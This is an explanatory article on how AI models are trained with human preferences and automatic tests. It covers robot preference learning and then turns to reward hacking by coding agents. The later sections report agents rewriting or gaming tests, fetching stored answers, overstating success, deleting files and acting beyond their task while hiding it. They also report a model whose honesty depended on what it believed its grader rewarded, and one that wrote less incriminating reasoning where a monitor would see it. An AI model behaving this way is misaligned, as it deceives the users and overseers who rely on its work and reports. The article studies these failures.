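In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic states that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In the later stages of training, Anthropic trains the model to behave in line with Claude's constitution, so human comparisons are one of several sources of guidance.

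Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists example instructions, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data as the data used after the model's initial training. Google (2026) gives the same list in a July summary of Gemini's training data.

OpenAI is less specific. Its card for GPT-5.6 mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide, which may include comparisons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short account of training, which explains that OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning but doesn't mention human comparisons. That omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

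None of these statements gives the number of comparisons or specifies whether people compared chat answers or agents' work. The same model often both chats and works as an agent, so a coding agent may have learned how to talk to users from human comparisons of chats and how to program from automatic tests.

### Robots that learn from people's choices

Robotics researchers publish more detail. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm on four household tasks. People watched videos of two complete attempts side by side and compared them on separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene or care, instead of choosing the better one overall.

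Suppose one attempt to serve toast uses the spatula but drops the toast, and another places the toast neatly but picks it up with the gripper. Judges who have to choose the better attempt overall might split evenly. The reward model would then learn that the attempts are equally good, but nothing about hygiene or neatness. Torne and colleagues therefore apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately, so that the reward model can learn about both. If the spatula attempt scores 1.5 points higher on hygiene and 1.5 points lower on neatness, the formula gives it an 82% chance of winning on hygiene and an 18% chance on neatness.

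The policy then learns to reproduce recorded attempts, each labelled with its score on every quality. When the robot is in use, a person requests high scores on the qualities that matter. The robot presumably has less opportunity to exploit the reward model than under ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't search freely for whatever scores highest.

| Task | Pairs judged | Success, separate qualities | Success, one overall choice | Success, imitating good attempts |
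|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Serve toast | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The version with one overall choice per pair did much worse, even though the researchers gave it three to six times as many pairs to make up for having fewer answers per pair. Each method had only 20 attempts per task, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but the difference in the averages is large. Judging several qualities after one viewing also took a little over half as much time per answer as making one overall choice.

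Robots trained only on success or failure learned to put the dishes in the right places but often dropped the plates. The reward covered where the plates ended up but not how they got there, which is a familiar cause of surprising behaviour. People could correct this by comparing how careful the attempts were. In the toast task, people named the qualities they were comparing and used 41 different labels. In the other three tasks, the researchers had listed the qualities beforehand, so people had less freedom to object to something unforeseen.

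*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects preferences from a person who supervises a robot arm and takes over when it moves badly. At each takeover, the program records the person's action as preferred and the robot's proposed action as rejected. The robot also receives a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects that it has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

The program has to decide how much weight to give the person's preference in each situation. It aims for

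weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_person − Q_robot)))

where *Q* is the total future reward that a neural network predicts for an action. The weight is high where the person's action looks much better than what the robot would do now. As the robot catches up, the weight falls towards one half. Where nobody intervened, training pushes it towards zero, so that advice about one situation doesn't spread to others.

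The arm succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best competing methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so the clear gain was on the ball task. People took over less often as training went on, according to a plot by Mo and colleagues, who do not give the total number of takeovers.

In the bell task, the robot learned to finish the job from the written success reward and learned how to do it from the person's takeovers. Without the preferences drawn from those takeovers, the arm hurried to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. Without reinforcement learning from the success reward, it pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts.

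In driving, the 2026 studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Kazantzidis and colleagues, described earlier, stayed in simulators.

### Why coding agents learn from tests

Programmers already write tests that check whether software works, and these tests can double as a reward. A training attempt typically goes like this:

1. The agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault.
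2. It reads files, edits code and runs commands, sometimes for hundreds of steps.
3. A separate program runs the tests on the result.
4. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

The check usually takes a few seconds of computing time, so a developer can run it after millions of attempts. It is also more consistent than human judgement. The same program normally gets the same result every time, and flattery or a confident explanation won't make a failed test pass.

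But a test suite is a written reward, with the same weakness as the score in CoastRunners. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that a check on the outcome gives the same score to very different behaviour, as long as the outcome passes. For example, if the tests for a sorting program use three lists, an agent gets a reward of 1 whether it writes a program that sorts any list or one that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers.

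Training may even favour the useless program. If the agent solves a hard problem in 10% of its honest attempts but fools the tests in 90% of its attempts to cheat, its average reward is 0.1 for honest work and 0.9 for cheating. Once the agent has discovered the trick, the learning algorithm pushes it towards cheating, as it pushed the boat towards the lagoon.

### How often do agents cheat?

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews the evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It reprints a test from June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On one task, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions. METR then tried adding requests to behave:

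- With "Please do not cheat", the rate stayed at 80%.
- With "Please do not reward hack", it fell to 70%.
- With an explanation that researchers would use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease, it was also 70%.
- With a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it rose to 95%.

These figures show that a model can still do what training has rewarded when it is clearly instructed not to. They come from a single task, so they aren't an estimate of how often models cheat in general.

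The cases from 2026 involve more steps. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. When the Qwen team, a Chinese developer, blocked some of the commands its agents used to fetch answers, the agents tried other commands. Agents looking for test answers also caused security incidents.

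Much of this happened on benchmarks, where the answers often exist somewhere and the agent has a reason to look for them. There are fewer stored answers in ordinary work, but an agent can still misreport what it did. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found high rates of both. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

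### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero collects mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up.

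Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, but it can also cheat in more ways when it gets stuck. Suppose a weaker model gets stuck on 50% of tasks and cheats on 40% of those, while a stronger model gets stuck on 20% and cheats on 80% of those. The weaker model then cheats on 20% of all tasks and the stronger one on 16%. On a benchmark made up only of tasks that neither can solve, the weaker model would cheat on 40% and the stronger one on 80%. Another benchmark in the review fits this explanation, because some models that behaved well on its standard tasks started cheating on harder versions.

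How each company trains its models presumably matters too, since difficulty doesn't explain why GPT models were the exception in one study and Claude models in another. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed both the initial training data and the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though it is more capable. However, OpenAI also found that it was less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, which makes its remaining misbehaviour harder for a monitor to catch.

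### Agents that aim for the grade

An agent can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests. It can also work out what its grader will reward and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

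The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and documents to give them different beliefs about their grader. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training instead of putting these claims in the prompt because models often recognise such prompts as tests.

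In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without the tool. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
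|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would earn the reward, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. Its honesty therefore depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests on harmless questions of programming style. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

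OpenAI trained these versions of o3 for capabilities, without any safety training, so the figures don't describe the product it released. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues nevertheless expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

Replacing tests with human comparisons wouldn't necessarily prevent reward seeking. The grader can be a reward model fitted to people's choices, and a reward-seeking agent would then aim for whatever it thinks those people approve of. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model trained in 80 environments that its developers knew it could cheat in. The model tampered with its own reward in simulated tests, but behaved well where there was no clear grader. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday use, but it is also a reason to be cautious about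 relying on tests in which the model knows it is being graded.

### What surprises users

A collection of complaints gives a rough idea of what goes wrong outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts. An AI model sorted them into categories, and one report can belong to several:

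| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |

Another 43.1% are labelled "other misalignment". By the same model's ratings, about 79% of the incidents did little or no harm, 17.1% took real effort to fix, and 3.4% did severe or irreversible harm.

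Overeager agents do more than the user asked, for instance by changing files that the user wanted left alone. Automatic tests could encourage this, because they reward finishing the task and rarely check for restraint. The reports don't cover how developers trained the agents, so they can't confirm this explanation.

The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to complain. The collection doesn't count sessions that went well, so it can't give a failure rate. Many of the posts come from programmers' websites, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. The categories also depend on what users notice. A missing folder is obvious, but a user may never find out that an agent rewrote a test, so the low figure for tampering could be an undercount.

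METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much more selective. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some form of deception. A list of chosen cases can't show how common the problem is either, but it confirms that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and hide it.

### Would human comparisons have prevented this?

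The simplest explanation of this evidence is that agents cheat because nobody looks at their work during training. A person comparing two attempts would probably reject the one that rewrote the tests, even without a rule against it. Much of the cheating is also easy to spot by reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat. An AI judge that read the agents' work was very good at detecting clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Overeagerness may be even easier to judge, since deleting a folder appears as a single line in the agent's command log.

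Anthropic and Google still collect human preferences for the models that their agents use. In research that Rogero summarises, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive in other ways. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, much as chat training had failed to carry over to the email agent. People would therefore have to compare the agents' actual work as well as chats.

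The opposite reading is that people couldn't have done that. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues often accepted short programs that were wrong, and an agent's work may run to thousands of lines. At experts' prices, a developer could afford only a tiny share of the comparisons needed for training. A hurried judge would also reward code for looking good, a failure that automatic tests avoid. Rogero expects checking code to become a bigger obstacle than writing it.

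Each reading fits a different kind of misbehaviour. People could probably have discouraged agents from rewriting tests and deleting folders at a reasonable cost, especially with an AI model to point out the suspicious steps. They would have helped much less with a subtle fault that the tests also missed. None of these studies trained the same coding agent with and without human comparisons of its work, so the evidence for either reading is indirect.

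The robot experiments suggest a way to divide the work between automatic checks and people. Mo and colleagues used an automatic check to determine whether the robot had pressed the bell, and relied on a person to object to how it moved. For a coding agent, tests could check whether the program works, while people compare short extracts from the record of what the agent did. Someone, or some program, would still have to choose the extracts, and people couldn't object to steps that were left out.
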